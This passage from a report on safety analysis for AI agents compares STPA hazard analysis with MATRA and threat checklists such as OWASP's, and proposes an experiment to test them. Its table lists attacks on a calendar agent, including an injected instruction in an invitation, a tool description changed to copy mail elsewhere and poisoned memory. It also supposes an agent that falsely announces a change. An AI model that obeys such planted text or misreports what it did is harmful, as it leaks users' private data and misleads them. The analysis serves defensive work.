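In a second experiment, the researchers sent 2,200 harmful requests, such as one for a report with racist medical claims. Adding safety rules to the prompts and a small model to screen content reduced the share that succeeded from 24.0% to 3.7%. The assistant's tools can only search, so the experiment tested harmful writing rather than harmful actions. The assistant also follows a fixed sequence of steps, and the tests did not cover accidents. The researchers report little loss of ordinary work but give no figure.

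The calendar leak would be easier to find with MATRA than with these probes. An analyst using MATRA would list event details as an asset and consider accidental disclosure as well as theft. The probes test what happens to malicious text, and the calendar agent never received any. To find the leak, a tester would have to think to run ordinary requests and check the emails for private details.

### Using taxonomies within a hazard analysis

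Taxonomies can help an analyst identify possible losses and attacks. Rismani and colleagues recommend using existing taxonomies of harm to identify losses at the start of the analysis. In MATRA, the analyst first defines the attacker's objectives, then consults catalogues from OWASP, MITRE, NIST and others, keeping only the attack techniques that the system's design makes possible.

The same approach works at each link in an STPA control structure. For the calendar agent, entries from the taxonomies suggest scenarios like these:

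| Link | Taxonomy entry | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar service to agent | Indirect prompt injection | A stranger's invitation contains an instruction to list the user's other events |
| Email tool's description to agent | Rug pull | A new description adds a false rule to copy every message to another address |
| Stored memory to agent, if it has any | Memory poisoning | The agent has saved a false address for Bob |
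| Agent to email service | Improper tool use | The agent emails a different Bob |
| Agent to user | Human-agent trust exploitation | The agent says it will share only the new time, and the user believes it |

The control structure adds details about the specific system that the taxonomies lack. For example, "memory poisoning" becomes a specific risk once the analyst knows that this agent stores addresses and that a wrong address leads to H1. If the agent has no memory, the analyst can drop the entry and record why.

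Some scenarios come only from the analysis. For example, an agent might announce a change that the calendar rejected. An analyst who asks what happens when a command comes in the wrong order will soon find this scenario, though it doesn't fit naturally under any attack. But an analyst who has never heard of a rug pull could study the diagram at length without considering that a tool's description might change after approval.

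### Cost and dependence on the analyst

Sources disagree on whether STPA is expensive. Leveson and Thomas say that in comparisons it found everything the older methods found and more, at much lower cost. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students analysed safety-critical software, and STPA was the most thorough of three methods but took the longest. The sample was small and the students were beginners, but Leveson and Thomas, as developers of STPA, aren't the best judges of its cost either.

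The work also grows with the number of tools. An agent connected to ten servers with nine tools each has 90 possible commands, so an analyst has 360 questions to consider before accounting for context. Grouping similar tools reduces that number. The handbook recommends starting with broad commands, such as "send data outside", and adding detail only where necessary.

Language models can write much of a hazard analysis, but somebody then has to review it. Hong and colleagues used an automated STPA tool on the medical-records assistant and got 5,138 candidate requirements, which would take about 86 hours to read at one minute each. They sampled 4% and had a model merge the duplicates. That was reasonable for a study, but it would be a risky way to decide what a hospital's agent may do.

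Results also depend on who does the analysis. Rismani and colleagues point out that analysts choose what to include, so a careless one can leave out the social factors that the method is meant to cover. They suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds study the same system and compare their lists. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly because newcomers get stuck at that step and partly to make gaps easier to find.

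Automated tools have the same weakness. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses language models to perform STPA and derives 29 principles for running it safely. Checking the tool is sensible, but if the same kind of model does both the analysis and the checking, it may miss the same hazard twice. At least one reviewer should be a person who knows how people use the system.

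### Agents that change while they run

The most serious objection to using STPA for agents is that an open-ended agent's control structure can change as it works, whereas an aircraft's stays much the same from one flight to the next. The agent can connect to a new server, write its own program or hand part of a task to another agent, and each of these adds links that weren't in the diagram. None of the work described here fully answers this objection.

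Research so far has mostly avoided the problem by concentrating on narrow agents. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of safety and security tests for agents. None of the 55 sets for general-purpose agents had checkable rules that applied across tasks, compared with five of the 25 for agents in a particular field.

Designers can still limit how much changes without review. They could write constraints for kinds of tool instead of individual tools, so that a rule about sending private data also covers an email server the user adds later. They could also require confirmation for every call to a new tool without reliable labels until someone has analysed it. Such rules would make an open-ended agent less convenient and wouldn't cover every new combination, but they would prevent the agent from using an unexamined tool without approval.

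### Whether it finds more than a checklist

There is little direct evidence that STPA would find more problems in an agent than a good checklist. The 2016 experiment compared it with two older engineering methods, not with a list of known threats. Mylius worked with a single scenario. Doshi et al., Rismani et al. and Van hamme et al. all show that their methods can identify plausible hazards, but none gave the same system to a second team with a checklist.

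Researchers could compare OWASP's list and STPA fairly without much difficulty. They could build an agent with known flaws, some from published attacks and others from ordinary combinations of tools. One group of engineers would use OWASP's list, another STPA, and a third both, all for the same number of hours. The researchers would count the flaws each group found, the false alarms and the fixes that worked. The group using only OWASP's list might well find more of the published attacks in the first day.

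Until someone runs that experiment, the choice between STPA and a checklist depends on the agent. A checklist is probably enough for an agent that only drafts text for its user to check. STPA is easier to justify for an agent that has a few fixed tools and can do something irreversible, such as sending a patient's details to the wrong person. That agent's control structure is small enough to draw, and the harm from one missed scenario could far outweigh the effort of the analysis.
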